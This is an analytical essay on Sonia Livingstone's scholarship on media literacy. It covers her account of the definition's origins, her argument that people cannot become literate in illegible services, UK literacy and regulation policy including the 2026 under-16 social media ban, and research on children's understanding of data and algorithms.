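# Sonia Livingstone on media literacy, algorithms and AI

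## The four-part definition of media literacy and its limits

Sonia Livingstone is a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, which she joined in 1990. She first studied how television viewers make sense of soap operas and talk shows, then turned to children's use of the internet at home. She has written on media literacy for more than twenty years, and many people credit her with defining it as "the ability to access, analyse, evaluate and create messages across a variety of ...".

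Teachers had applied the idea of "reading" to film and television long before the internet. By the early 2000s governments wanted the public to have similar abilities online, and in 2003 the UK gave its new communications regulator, Ofcom, a legal duty to promote media literacy. Livingstone shared the aim but argued that people can learn to read a medium only as far as its makers have made it readable. In both her early work on literacy and her later work on algorithms and AI, she considered how far teaching can help users when the services they use are hard to read.

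### Where the definition came from

In *Media literacy and the challenge of new information and communication technologies* (2004), a short article in *The Communication Review*, Livingstone credited the four-part definition to "a key conference a decade ago". This was a 1992 meeting of media educators and advocates, which the Aspen Institute convened in the United States, according to the open textbook *Media and digital literacies*. Patricia Aufderheide edited the conference report in 1993. Christ and Potter took up the definition again in *Media Literacy, Media Education, and the Academy* (1998), their introduction to a journal symposium on media literacy.

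The wording changed over time. Livingstone (2003), in *The Changing Nature and Uses of Media Literacy*, the longer working-paper version of her article, quoted the conference's wording as the ability "to access, analyse, evaluate and communicate messages in a variety of forms". She thought "content creation" was a better label for the fourth part, because every part of literacy helps people communicate, while the fourth is about making something. Livingstone and Van der Graaf (2010), in the encyclopedia entry *Media literacy*, quoted the familiar sentence, including "create" and "contexts", from Christ and Potter and again credited the 1992 conference, so "create" was not Livingstone's contribution either.

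People still came to credit Livingstone with the definition, probably in part because of how she presented it. The abstract of her 2004 article gives no source for it, and the credit appears only in the body. *What is media literacy?* (2004), her piece for the magazine *InterMedia*, introduces it with the words "I define media literacy as" and cites her own working paper. The timing probably helped too, since British policymakers had just acquired a duty to promote media literacy and needed a definition.

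### The four components

Livingstone's main contribution in 2004 was to ask whether each part of a definition that grew out of print and broadcasting would work for the internet. She treated the four components as supporting one another, not as stages to complete in order. For example, someone who learns to make a video gets better at analysing other people's, and someone who can judge a source finds new uses for the internet, which widens their access.

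Livingstone argued that **access** is a social process that continues after a household buys a computer, not just a matter of having one. In the working paper, she wrote that it depends on money for upgrades as well as for the machine, free time, a neighbour who can help, where the computer stands in the home and who may use it. In her example, many adults get one email address and keep it, while children may set up several, under different identities, for different circles of friends. She expected access to remain unequal even after households had computers, because money, time and help remain unequal.

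**Analysis** means knowing how a text works, including its genre, who speaks in it and whom it addresses. Media teachers already had a scheme for this from David Buckingham, a British scholar of media education, who had set out six topics for students to ask about: the agencies behind a text, its category, technology, language, audience and way of representing the world. Livingstone considered this a valuable start, but noted that many of the tools of analysis, such as narrative, authorial voice and literary merit, came from print and might fit the web badly. Adapting them even to television had taken teachers considerable work. In a footnote to the working paper, she added that the internet and the teaching of internet literacy were developing together, and that nobody could yet specify exactly what people should become literate in. Printed texts, by contrast, had existed long before schools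 taught everyone to read them, and critics had studied television for decades before media education began.

Livingstone thought the internet had changed **evaluation** more than the other parts of media literacy. When few people could publish or broadcast, filters such as professional standards, market pressure and ideology determined what reached the public, so critical teaching concentrated on those filters and their effects. Now that almost anyone can publish, the filters are fewer and of different kinds, and she concluded that the basis of critical literacy must change too. Readers have to do much of the checking that editors once did, but she was less sure what standard they should apply. In the working paper, she wrote that everyone agrees children should be able to tell an authoritative site on the Holocaust from one that denies it, but she left open whether the agriculture ministry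 or Greenpeace gives the better account of an environmental hazard. A teacher who answers that question takes a political position.

Some definitions leave out **creation**. Livingstone noted that, historically, societies taught people to write only after a further struggle, following the one over teaching them to read. She distinguished three arguments for including creation. The pedagogic argument is that people understand media best by making some. The employment argument is that a growing information sector needs the skills. The third, from cultural politics, is that citizens have a right to represent themselves and to take part in culture. Which argument a government accepts matters, because a web design course for job-seekers would satisfy the second but do little for the third. The evidence for all three was thin, and she asked for research on whether making media improves understanding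 of it.

Ofcom settled on a shorter formula: "the ability to access, understand and create communications in a variety of contexts". It merged analysis and evaluation into "understand", losing the four-part definition's only word for judgement. A person can understand an advertisement without asking who paid for it. Livingstone, Van Couvering and Thumim found the formula workable as a guide to the literature in *Adult Media Literacy*, a research review that Ofcom commissioned in October 2004, but only after they had split "understanding" back into comprehension and critique. To its credit, Ofcom kept creation, which is missing from the government's explanatory note on the regulator's duty. The note, which Livingstone had quoted in 2003, refers to understanding published material, knowing why someone selected it and controlling what one receives. Livingstone considered evaluation and creation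 the most contentious components and also the most important for democracy, since without them people are only choosy consumers.

### A printed book and a web page

Livingstone's best illustration of how much a reader's skill depends on the medium is the printed book. Its opening pages give the author's name, often with a biography or an institution, followed by the publisher and the date. Practised readers hardly notice that they use the date to judge whether the contents may be out of date, the publisher to judge what sort of selection the text has passed, and the author's post to judge whether he or she is likely to know the subject. The contents page, subheadings, bibliography and index help in the same way. She pointed out that all these features are conventions with a history, which people have learned to take for granted over centuries of print.

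Suppose the same reader then sees the text on a web page with no author, publisher or date. The reader has the same skills as with the book but lacks the information needed to use them. Livingstone made this comparison in the working paper, where she asked how anyone is to judge authenticity without an author. Further lessons in evaluation will not supply the missing information, though they may teach the reader to be suspicious when it is absent.

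Adding the missing details is not enough either. She observed that as literacy programmes teach people which signs of expertise to look for, organisations of all kinds can redesign their sites to display those signs. A publisher's name on a book was some evidence of selection because getting published was hard, whereas anyone can type the name of an impressive institution at the foot of a web page. Better teaching does not remove this limit, because people who make misleading sites can learn the same lesson as their readers.

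Livingstone and colleagues later extended the comparison. Nobody calls a reader illiterate because a book is badly written or typeset. By the same reasoning, they argued, a viewer is not at fault when a news programme gives no accessible information about its sources. They also argued that users are less able to evaluate search results when a search engine looks unbiased but follows commercial priorities they cannot see. The researchers called for research into the "legibility" of content to complement research into the public's literacy. For online services, legibility means how far a service lets its users see and understand how it works.

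Search engines are a harder case than badly printed books. In 2003 Livingstone expected better design to remove many of the frustrations of computer interfaces. That expectation is reasonable for confusing menus and rude error messages, which serve nobody. It is much less safe for a search engine's commercial priorities, since the company may have no reason to reveal them and a smoother interface can make them harder to notice.

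### Necessary but not sufficient

Livingstone therefore called the four components necessary but not sufficient. A list of abilities describes the person and leaves out the text and the technology. It also leaves out the institutions that decide what counts as knowledge and who benefits from having it. In place of the list she proposed to see literacy as a relationship among three processes:

1. the representation of knowledge, culture and values, in symbols and in material form;
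2. the spread of interpretative skills through a population that is unequal to begin with;
3. the management, especially by the state, of the power that literacy gives to those who have it.

The four components belong almost entirely to the second process. Researchers had barely studied the first process for the internet, and Livingstone thought they could say little about anyone's literacy in the medium until they had a sound account of it.

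Livingstone bases her claim that literacy is "a co-production of the interactive engagement between technology and user" on the link between the first two processes. In the working paper, she argued that when communication fails, poor interface design may be as much to blame as poor education, and asked whether responsibility lies with an illiterate reader or an illiterate text. Differences between users still matter, since Livingstone and colleagues reported that income seems to matter more for basic access to the internet and education more for critical understanding. But the idea of co-production provides no way to divide responsibility in a given case. If a teenager mistakes an advertisement for news, a regulator cannot use the idea to decide whether to change how media literacy is taught or how advertisements are labelled.

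Livingstone herself set out a respectable case against her position at the time, which was that the internet might not demand a new literacy. Perhaps it only puts familiar contents on a screen. Libraries and encyclopedias had always held competing authorities and invited people to read out of order, so the old literacy might be enough, with a little keyboard practice. She judged the arguments on both sides inconclusive. Her co-production claim does not depend on the answer, because it is already true of the printed book.

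The third process involves politics. She quoted the media scholar John Hartley, who argued that literacy "is not and never has been a personal attribute", since those in power can use it for social control and others can use it for emancipation. According to the working paper, the British government's trade department in 2003 wanted a skilled workforce and demanding consumers, the education department wanted a literate population, and the Home Office wanted people to avoid illegal material. These are different goals, and the four-part definition doesn't help in choosing among them. She also noted that promoting literacy could shift responsibility for media use from the state to individuals, an objection she later developed much further.

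Some later definitions have moved slightly in her direction. *What's in a name* (2024), Media Literacy Now's glossary for American advocates and policymakers, extends the ability to decode media messages to "the systems in which they exist". Under this definition, a literate person should know about these systems, but literacy is still an individual ability.

### Can anyone measure it, and is "literacy" the right word?

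One objection to a definition this broad is that nobody can measure it, so nobody can tell whether teaching works. The best evidence comes from *Reviewing media literacy intervention studies for validity* (Potter and Thai, 2019), which examined 88 published tests of media literacy teaching and compared what each study measured with the definition it gave. Of these studies, 22 gave no definition, 21 used an existing one, and 45 offered their own. None of the 88 measured everything in its definition. Many studies intended to test skills asked people how skilled they believed they were. To show the problem, Potter and Thai imagined a study that claims to measure critical thinking but asks only whether people feel confident about thinking critically.

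This is damaging, but the breadth of the definition is only part of the problem. Potter and Thai judged each study by its own definition, so researchers could have chosen a narrow one and measured all of it, but none did. A shorter definition also would not fix the flaw of asking people to rate themselves. Livingstone had predicted this kind of trouble in 2003, when she called attempts to measure levels of media literacy "fraught": people are skilled in some areas and not in others, apply their skills inconsistently and tend to overclaim. Her own extension of the concept makes measurement harder still. If literacy is partly a property of the technology, a test that examines only the user will miss part of it, and a score may fall because a company has redesigned its site. Researchers would have to assess the service as well as the person, which is what the call for work on legibility amounts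 to.

Livingstone had doubts about the word "literacy" itself. In the 2004 article, she wrote that it is opaque, belongs to a world of authoritative printed books, and stigmatises people who lack literacy. Her fullest discussion of the word is in a conference lecture, *Engaging with media* (2007). Drawing on the critic Raymond Williams, she explained that English speakers did not need the word until the late nineteenth century, when many people could read but were not "literary", meaning versed in the books that educated society admired. The word has kept a connotation of social rank since then.

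Livingstone kept the term "literacy" nonetheless, because she thought the alternatives were worse. "Audience" does not suit people who write and search as well as watch. "Skill" and "competence" describe only the person, and she argued that people who use these words tend to criticise the user as gullible or incompetent, rather than the provider who produced a biased or incoherent text. "Literacy" at least implies something to be read, and literate readers need legible texts. The argument is good, but it depends heavily on an English word. She noted in the same lecture that the term *Medienkompetenz* was spreading in German, and it expresses the idea of competence she wanted to avoid. The four-part definition also begins with "the ability to", so someone who knows only that sentence credited to her would find nothing in it about the provider.

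## The objection to literacy in place of regulation

Section 11 of the Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to bring about media literacy or to encourage others to do so. The Act does not define media literacy, and it gave Ofcom no power to enforce this duty, unlike most of its other duties. The government was deregulating the communications industries at the time, so Livingstone had reason to worry early on that responsibility would shift to individuals. By 2018, when she developed this worry into a full argument, the UK had fifteen years' experience of the policy.

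### Fifteen years of a literacy duty

Wallis and Buckingham (2016), in *Media Literacy: The UK's undead cultural policy*, traced the duty's history through official documents and interviews. Officials first took up media literacy in the late 1990s in response to concern about violence on screen. By 2003, in their reading, ministers wanted it to equip "citizen-consumers" for a market with more choice and less central control. In its 2004 strategy, Ofcom told people to take more responsibility for what their families watched, adding, "We will all become gatekeepers for content coming into our homes."

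Companies had to do much less. Under a voluntary 2008 code, they promised clear information about content that might be unsuitable or offensive, but each company decided which content that was. The broadcaster Sky did not sign. Ofcom and the Home Office also developed a quality mark for internet filtering software, but Wallis and Buckingham could find only one product that had earned it.

In the first of two 2018 posts for an LSE policy blog, Livingstone dated the decline of media literacy policy to 2010. Until then, she wrote, Ofcom had promoted media literacy with some vigour, with money and political support from the government. The new coalition government withdrew both that year, and she saw little progress afterwards except on internet access and safety. Wallis and Buckingham think the decline began earlier. They found that Ofcom had already narrowed its work to online safety and getting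 more people online, and that only a quarter of its listed partners had wider aims. In 2009 the Labour government's *Digital Britain* White Paper called media literacy "a technocratic and specialist term" and proposed a plan for "digital participation" instead. If they are right, restoring the pre-2010 funding would not have been enough, because critical teaching was already disappearing before the funding was cut.

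In both accounts, the education department was missing. Robin Blake, then Ofcom's head of media literacy, called it "the elephant that never turned up in the room".

### The argument of the 2018 posts

Alarm about fake news brought media literacy back into political debate. After a Westminster seminar on the subject, Livingstone observed that people everywhere were suggesting education as an alternative to regulation, yet the suggestion rarely led to policies or money. Mentioning literacy seemed enough to turn attention away from unpopular or difficult measures. The teachers and education officials who would have to do the work were seldom at the meetings.

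"I am 100% in favour of educating the public," Livingstone wrote in her second post, based on a talk at a UNESCO event. But she objected to politicians who treated education as a quick and cheap substitute for regulation.

Education is slow and expensive. It needs a teaching method, trained teachers, materials and assessment, and it takes years to educate a child. Governments run entire ministries for it and still face constant criticism of the results. A company's one-off awareness campaign cannot replace it. Livingstone added that anyone who objects to the cost should also work out what it costs to have a population that cannot manage its own privacy, security and health information.

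Education also never reaches everyone. The UK still struggles to teach its whole population to read, and adults who have left education are harder to reach than pupils. Even in schools, Media Studies, which Livingstone thought offered the most rounded account of the media, was optional and made up only 8% of GCSE entries in England in 2016. Education tends to help people who are already ahead, so a programme without careful targeting can widen the gap. Livingstone asked how much of the money for media literacy went to those who most needed it, and admitted that she did not know.

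The list of things to teach keeps growing. In a single day on Twitter, Livingstone read calls for the public to understand discriminatory automated decisions, see through disinformation, notice when an abuser is spying through smart-home devices and weigh the privacy costs of smart cities. No curriculum can cover all this without priorities. She also thought the rush to deal with each new harm kept postponing creativity and participation, especially for children.

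Few media literacy programmes have evidence that they work. Many are small, depend on a few enthusiasts and lack steady funding. They tend to record how many people they reach rather than what those people learned or still know a year later. Livingstone asked why the field had so few randomised trials and costed comparisons when other kinds of education had them.

She concluded from these points that when governments fear they lack the power to take on the big platforms, they leave individuals to become media-savvy and cope alone. Individuals can hardly succeed where governments cannot, she argued, so they carry the burden and then take the blame. She called this "responsibilising", a term Wallis and Buckingham had already applied to British media literacy policy, citing the sociologist Nikolas Rose. She also argued that nobody can learn to read what a service hides, a point that became central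 to her work on algorithms.

Livingstone therefore proposes that before prescribing literacy for a problem, policymakers should say what the problem is and what part, if any, the media play in it. They should also set out a "theory of change", an account of how each measure will help to produce the intended result. She wants a named organisation to coordinate the work and evaluate the outcomes, and regulators and companies to have their own tasks, so that media teachers do not have to solve the whole problem alone. In her first post, she had also called for media literacy to become compulsory in schools and for Ofcom to resume promoting it as well as researching it. She wanted this teaching to produce citizens who argue, organise and protest, and feared that lessons in online kindness would make them merely dutiful.

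### What the evidence shows

Livingstone later co-wrote a review of the evidence with three colleagues, *The Potential for Media Literacy to Combat Misinformation* (Anstead, Edwards and colleagues, 2025). It is a rapid evidence assessment, a quicker form of systematic review. Ofcom commissioned the original version, which Edwards, Stoilova and colleagues wrote without Livingstone. The researchers searched sixteen databases for peer-reviewed studies in English from 2011 to March 2021 and found 1,767. They kept the 159 that tested a measure and assessed its effect. Of these, 61 mainly concerned technical measures such as warning labels and fact-checking tools, 62 concerned media literacy practices, and 36 connected the two.

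Some media literacy teaching has worked. Lessons in evaluating digital content made 68 American students aged 16 and 17 significantly better at checking claims and at lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about it. In an online experiment with 2,159 people, players of *Bad News*, a game that teaches the techniques of misinformation, became better at recognising those techniques without becoming more sceptical of real news.

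Other results were less encouraging. In a Ukrainian experiment with 412 participants, people who took the training were more sceptical of both true and false news, and the effect lasted up to a year. After a Spanish workshop on spotting automated Twitter accounts, 55 young adults used more criteria to judge accounts than before but were slightly less accurate. Fourteen Austrian schoolchildren learned more about finding health information, but experts rated only 10% of the websites they opened as good or fair. When Australian professionals who support autistic children took training in debunking myths, the effect had disappeared six weeks later.

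The Ukrainian result is the most awkward for anyone who wants to teach people to evaluate information. A person who distrusts true and false reports alike may share fewer falsehoods, but has not learned to tell true reports from false ones. Their distrust would still count as a success in a test that includes only false stories.

The evidence supports Livingstone's complaint about evaluation, though it doesn't show that teaching fails. Most of the studies took place in the United States, and they tended to use pupils or university students. Platforms release little data on what people do online, so researchers often measured what participants intended to do or thought of their own abilities, a weakness Potter and Thai had also found. The studies also predate the widespread use of generative AI. Training also still reaches too few people. Anstead and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which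 only 9% of Europeans aged 16 to 70 had received training in using online tools against misinformation, although 58% were interested in it.

In 2018 Livingstone asked for randomised trials. Seven years later, she and her co-authors still wanted more rigorous and longer studies, but they doubted that these would produce a simple verdict. They wrote that trying to predict specific effects "might be a lost cause" because effects vary so much with the user, the platform and the time, and they suggested studying what causes the variation. That is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't help a minister choose between spending on teachers and spending on enforcement.

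The evidence on digital skills is also mixed. Livingstone, Mascheroni and Stoilova (2021), in *The outcomes of gaining digital skills for young people's lives and wellbeing*, reviewed 34 survey studies of 12- to 17-year-olds. About two-thirds of the studies examined opportunities and other benefits, and a third examined risks. More skilled teenagers took up more online opportunities and gained more from online information. Greater skill was also indirectly linked to encountering more risks, though it was unclear whether more skilled teenagers came to more harm. All the studies were cross-sectional, with participants surveyed at only one point in time, so they cannot show whether skills caused any of this. Teenagers who spend more time online may both gain more skills and encounter more risks.

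Livingstone and colleagues found that information skills were linked to good outcomes, while technical skills were linked to mixed or even negative ones. They found little research on the outcomes of communication or creative skills, so the case for teaching children to create media had little more evidence behind it than in 2004. These findings count against the hope, described by Livingstone in 2018, that England's new computing curriculum would be the right home for media literacy. They also mean that governments should not expect better skills to keep children away from risk.

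### Must individuals fail where governments fail?

The weakest step in the 2018 argument is the claim that individuals can hardly succeed where governments cannot, because the two are often attempting different things. A government may be unable to write a workable law against false news, but a student who has learned lateral reading can still find out who runs a website. The claim holds much better for problems built into a service. A teenager cannot change what a company collects about her or how it ranks her feed, however much she is taught, and leaving the service may mean losing touch with her friends.

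Livingstone's conclusion can hold without the stronger claim. If teaching helps only some people, a policy that relies on it will leave the rest unprotected, and they are likely to be those with the least education and support. Blaming them would be unfair even if many other people had learned to cope.

Her other premises apply to regulation as well. It too is slow and expensive, struggles to keep up with new technology and needs evaluation. She acknowledged "regulatory difficulties" in 2018, but she examined the weaknesses of teaching far more closely than those of regulation. British history also only partly supports the idea that literacy displaces regulation. Literacy can give ministers an excuse for inaction, and the period around 2003 fits the idea well. But after 2010 the government cut its support for literacy without adopting strong platform regulation, and since the Online Safety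 Act of 2023 it has expanded both.

Free expression is a harder objection, because regulation, unlike media education, can silence people. In her second post, Livingstone mentions "clashes of positive and negative rights" as one reason why calls for regulation stall, but does not say how to settle them. Buckingham addresses the danger more directly in *Taking charge*, written the same year. His example is a bill from the Labour MP Lucy Powell to outlaw "online hate, fake news and radicalisation", which did not explain how anyone would identify these things. He also asks whether people would want Donald Trump, who often complained of fake news, to regulate it. But he does not accept that the existing platforms are free either, since a few companies own them and sell their users' data.

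Buckingham shares much of Livingstone's diagnosis. He called media literacy "an individualistic strategy", under which consumers had to regulate themselves as the government withdrew. He concluded that the country needs both regulation and media education, and that without a proper school programme, media literacy is little more than well-meaning rhetoric. He also wanted education to connect with campaigns for media reform, so that students would learn to imagine and demand different media as well as understand existing media.

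The danger to expression depends on what a law regulates. A rule that turns off autoplay doesn't require anyone to decide what is false, as a rule against false news does. This is one reason to prefer safety by design, although rules about ranking still affect whose posts people see. Barring a whole age group from a service limits what those people can say there, whether or not they would have done any harm.

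### The ban on social media for under-16s

The UK is about to ban social media companies from serving children under 16. Keir Starmer's government announced the policy in June 2026, and his successor as Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has kept it. *Childhood first* (2026), an announcement from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, sets out the terms. From 26 May 2027, services covered by the rules must use "highly-effective age checks" to keep under-16s off their platforms. Ofcom will publish the list of these services in May, and the government expects it to include YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest.

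The rules cover platforms where users can view other users' content and which meet one of two further conditions:

- the platform has an infinite feed;
- the platform combines persuasive features, such as displayed likes, disappearing stories or recommender algorithms, with a prominent way for users to interact.

Messaging, educational, health and music services remain open to children. The government also plans to introduce further rules by May 2027. For under-16s, these would cover livestreaming and contact with strangers. For 16- and 17-year-olds, overnight curfews would be on and autoplay off by default, though they could change both settings.

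The ban is a hard case for Livingstone because it meets her complaint about responsibilising, and a critic could reasonably ask what more she wants. In its July response to the public consultation, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government stated that responsibility for compliance "sits with platforms, not with children themselves". Parents of children under 16 will no longer have to manage controls on the banned services.

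She answers that companies should make services suitable for children instead of shutting them out. She makes this argument in EU Kids Online's *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media* (2026), written with Elisabeth Staksrud and Kjartan Ólafsson. The network surveyed 29,169 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 European countries between April 2025 and April 2026. Only 48% said they felt safe online. While 33% said they would feel safer with age restrictions, 45% disagreed. Most also agreed that a ban would limit their freedom and rights, according to LSE's *Social Media Bans*. In the six countries with figures on social media profiles, 34% of children aged 9 to 11 had one, although many services set their minimum age at 13.

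The researchers accepted that an enforceable ban might reduce some risks for some younger children while also taking away important opportunities. They judged bans "unlikely to be effective or sufficient on their own" and recommended combining safety by design with platform accountability, digital literacy and support for children.

The survey supports only part of this. It shows that children have mixed feelings about bans and would lose things they value. But feeling safer under a ban would not necessarily make them safer, and the researchers state that their findings do not establish whether social media causes harm. The survey also did not compare a ban with better design, so the preference for safety by design rests more on children's rights and on judgement than on the survey's findings.

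British consultation results are no more decisive. The government reported that nine in ten parents supported a ban and that two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms. Yet 34% of respondents to its children's survey opposed age restrictions, and 47% wanted under-16s to have access to some platforms. The people who answered had chosen to take part. The Wellcome Trust will fund studies of the ban's effect on mental health, involving tens of thousands of teenagers, which may provide better evidence. Media literacy programmes have rarely been evaluated on that scale.

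A ban could also encourage safety by design. Because the British rules define platforms partly by their features, a company might be able to leave their scope by removing its infinite feed and other persuasive features. If companies keep those features and check ages instead, the services will stay the same for everyone else and children will lose access, though some will get in anyway. DSIT cited a finding from Internet Matters, a British online safety charity, that 32% of children admitted having bypassed age checks, most often by entering a false birth date.

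Charities had warned in June that a blanket ban could backfire, Constantin reported in *UK under-16 social media ban* (2026). On 6 October many of them signed Internet Matters' *Joint letter on children's media literacy* (2026), alongside academics, a teachers' union and the technology trade body techUK. The letter went to Burnham, to the Culture Secretary and to Lucy Powell, who was by then Education Secretary. The signatories called media literacy a "crucial accompaniment" to the ban. They argued that children would still use games, search engines and AI tools, and that those who got round the ban might hide what they had seen for fear of punishment. Others, they said, would reach 16 with little preparation for the platforms they could then join.

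The signatories also wrote that literacy "cannot compensate for weak online safety regulation" and must not shift responsibility onto children and families. They asked for funded teacher training and for one minister to lead the work across government. All of this is close to Livingstone's position in 2018. They wanted transferable skills to take priority over a growing checklist of platforms and harms. That would help with the expanding syllabus she had complained about.

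The government has accepted part of this case. It plans to embed media literacy across school subjects in England and aims to double its spending on media literacy campaigns. In July it reported that its first campaign had made parents more aware of online harms and improved their conversations with their children. Livingstone's test, however, was what people learn. Schools will not start teaching the new curriculum until September 2028, sixteen months after the ban begins, so teenagers who turn 16 in between will be able to open accounts before those lessons start. Guidance in force since September 2026 does already ask schools to cover deepfakes and misinformation in relationships and health education, though.

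## What children understand of data and algorithms, and what design hides

Lessons about deepfakes and misinformation teach pupils to judge individual messages. A pupil may learn to do that well without learning why a service showed her a particular message or what it recorded while she was looking. Since the early 2010s, Livingstone's research has moved from messages towards the systems that deliver them.

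### Social media literacy

Livingstone (2014), in *Developing social media literacy*, applied media literacy to sites such as Facebook, where conversation becomes text that people can keep, copy and pass on to an audience the writer never expected. Social media literacy therefore covers decoding, evaluating and creating communication that is both media content and a way of dealing with other people. It includes understanding a site's affordances, which are the actions its design makes possible or easy, such as tagging a friend in a photo.

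EU Kids Online researchers spoke to children aged 9 to 16 in nine countries in 2013. Livingstone analysed 48 interviews and 26 focus groups from the Czech Republic, Romania, Spain and the UK. Children aged 9 to 11 mainly wanted to know what was real and what was fake. Those aged 11 to 13 cared more about what was fun, even if it was fake or broke the rules. Those aged 14 to 16 asked what was valuable to them, and many had become choosier about friends.

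Livingstone warned that these stages are not a fixed sequence and that later ones are not better. The researchers spoke to different children at each age, so they could not trace how any one child developed. Livingstone also noted that children had learned the messages of safety campaigns more easily than they had changed their behaviour. For example, "Don't talk to strangers" is hard to follow on a site that children join to make new friends.

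These children mostly discussed things that were visible on the screen, such as likes, tags and friend requests. Livingstone later turned to children's data, much of which services collect out of sight.

### What children know about their data

Stoilova, Nandagiri and Livingstone (2019), in *Children's understanding of personal data and privacy online*, mapped English-language research from 2007 to 2019. They found very few studies of younger children, although children now use the internet from infancy. To organise the research, they separated three contexts for privacy: towards other people, towards institutions such as schools, and towards companies. They also separated three types of data:

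- **Data given** are what people contribute about themselves or others, usually knowingly, such as a photo or a date of birth.
- **Data traces** are what people leave behind as they use a service, often without noticing, such as their location or the time they spend on a page.
- **Inferred data** are what an organisation works out from the other two, such as a profile of someone's interests.

A child who is careful about what she posts protects only part of her privacy, because friends mostly see the data she has given, while companies profit most from what they infer about her.

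Stoilova, Livingstone and Nandagiri used this framework in their own fieldwork. *Digital by Default* (2020) reports on 28 focus groups with 169 children aged 11 to 16 at six secondary schools in England, Scotland and Wales. Schools chose the participants from volunteers, aiming for a mix of backgrounds, grades and digital skills. Each session began with familiar topics, such as how children choose apps, which let the children show what they already knew before the discussion moved on to the harder topics of tracking and profiling.

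The children knew most about keeping things private from other people. They removed posts, untagged photos, gave false details and switched between accounts. They rarely thought of their school as holding personal data until the researchers raised the subject, and then they mostly trusted the school. One boy of 11 or 12 explained, "they're my school, they're going to keep my data safe." When the researchers asked further, the children realised they knew little about how schools used their data or whether schools shared it.

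Companies' collection of data puzzled the children most. Most could connect an advertisement to an earlier search and understood that advertisers targeted them. But most were surprised that companies collected details such as browser type or time spent on a page, and that these had any value. Several could not see why a company would want data about someone as ordinary as themselves.

Younger children and those with less digital experience tended to understand least about companies. Stoilova and colleagues think this is partly because children first learn about privacy from dealing with people they know, and then apply the same rules to businesses. Some trusted an app because their friends used it, or thought that tactics such as a false name or private browsing would protect them from companies as well as from parents, although a company can still record what a user does under a false name.

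Schools had done little to correct this. They mostly taught online safety, including what to share and with whom, and little about how businesses use data. Pupils at schools with a broader curriculum seemed notably more knowledgeable, and there were hints that critical discussion at home helped too. This is encouraging for teaching data literacy, but the researchers did not test pupils before and after lessons, and the schools may have differed in other ways. Focus groups of volunteers also cannot show what proportion of British children hold a given belief.

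Even the most knowledgeable children could not follow how companies combine and pass on data. They wanted to know where their data went, who kept it and for how long. The researchers could not answer many of these questions with certainty, and a teacher probably could not either.

The researchers suggested a practical way for schools to teach the subject. They hold a great deal of data about their pupils, so they could use their own handling of it as a lesson that lasts for years. A school can tell a pupil what it has recorded and why, provided it knows what its software suppliers do with the information.

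### Data, algorithmic and platform literacy

The children's questions concerned **data literacy**, which means understanding what data a service collects, what it infers from that data and who uses those inferences. **Algorithmic literacy** means knowing that automated systems select and rank what people see, and being able to judge and respond to that. Having one does not guarantee having the other. Few children in the focus groups went from explaining targeted advertising to recognising that similar methods shaped the rest of what they saw online.

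**Platform literacy** is broader and means understanding how a particular social media service works, including its design, ranking and commercial aims. Suppose a girl watches a whole video about dieting. With data literacy, she knows the app may have recorded this and inferred an interest. With algorithmic literacy, she expects more such videos and tries skipping them. With platform literacy, she also knows which controls this app offers, how it differs from its rivals and why the company wants her to keep watching.

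The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a British suicide prevention charity, defines these terms similarly. It calls for "critical algorithmic literacy", which combines a critical understanding of algorithms with the practical skills to deal with them, to complement stronger regulation. The charity also argues that lessons about underlying systems can help with harmful content of all kinds, which would be useful to teachers facing a growing list of online harms.

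Carrigan (2018), in *What is platform literacy?*, defined platform literacy as the ability to understand how platforms shape what people do on them, mostly in ways users cannot see. He feared that without it people would fall into "a diffuse paranoia", sure that someone was manipulating them but unable to say who.

Livingstone's 2004 article remains a starting point for some of this work. Das (2025), in *Literacies*, a chapter of her book on parents and algorithms, cites it in treating algorithm literacy as a part of media and digital literacy. Drawing on research with 30 parents, she gives algorithm literacy four parts for parents:

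1. awareness that algorithms are present;
2. the technical competence to use services that rely on them;
3. the critical capacity to make sense of what algorithms represent;
4. the ability to champion their children's interests, including by shaping the role of algorithms in their lives.

The first three adapt older ideas about understanding, skill and criticism. The fourth is more unusual because it concerns acting for someone else. The parents took this role seriously, but Das found their abilities uneven. A government that treated her list as a standard parents must meet would make them answerable for systems they did not build.

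Researchers do not agree on how to measure understanding of data and algorithms. *What Do We Know About Algorithmic Literacy?* (2023), a review of the field, says that theories and measures vary partly because the algorithms are secret. Researchers need to know how a feed works to mark people's answers about it, and often only the company has that information.

### The legibility argument

Livingstone's 2018 post on media literacy contains the line that people "cannot learn to be literate in what is illegible". Livingstone added that nobody can teach data literacy without transparency, and concluded that people's literacy depends on how companies design their digital environment and how governments regulate it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

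1. To become literate in a service, people must learn how it works.
2. They cannot learn what a company hides or presents in a form they cannot understand.
3. Many companies hide or obscure how they collect data and rank content.
4. Therefore, teaching alone cannot make people fully literate in these services. Companies must also make them legible, or governments must require it.

Terms and conditions are an everyday example, because a child has to accept them to use a service but cannot follow their legal language. One girl of 13 or 14 told Stoilova and colleagues, "there is quite weird language on purpose to trip you up". Every word is on the screen and a lawyer could read it, so the company has not literally hidden anything. Legibility depends on who is reading, which fits Livingstone's earlier view that user and technology produce literacy together.

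Critics can challenge the first premise, because people learn workable rules about systems they cannot inspect. Besharat Mann found that teenagers and young adults knew about the algorithm and responded by ignoring content on purpose to avoid seeing more of it, which she calls "reciprocal algorithmic manipulation" (described in Wesleyan University, 2026). *'It can also be a really positive place'* (Multas and Kulmala, 2025) describes young people who built a more supportive feed by seeking out positive content and avoiding negative content.

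Children may not need to know the word "algorithm" to notice that skipping videos changes what comes next. In *Young people, algorithms and news*, an Australian survey of 627 people aged 12 to 16, only 40% were familiar with the term in the context of digital news.

This is a good objection to the claim that people can learn nothing about an illegible service, but Livingstone does not need to claim that much. People learn rules of this kind by trial and error, which works only where they can see the results. A teenager can check whether her feed has changed but not whether an advertiser now has a different profile of her. *Learning in and about a filtered universe*, another study of young people and social media, found that students' practical knowledge closely followed the features of the interfaces they used. The researchers wanted media education to also teach how the whole system works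 and its political consequences, which students were unlikely to learn from using the interfaces.

The other objection is that the remedy, disclosure, may not produce understanding even when a company publishes everything it should. Children in the 2020 study had noticed the cookie messages that appeared on every site they visited after new European data protection rules came in. One boy of 11 or 12 was not sure what cookies were but thought it was "a good thing if you agree". He had learned from the messages that he needed to make a decision, but little about what he was deciding.

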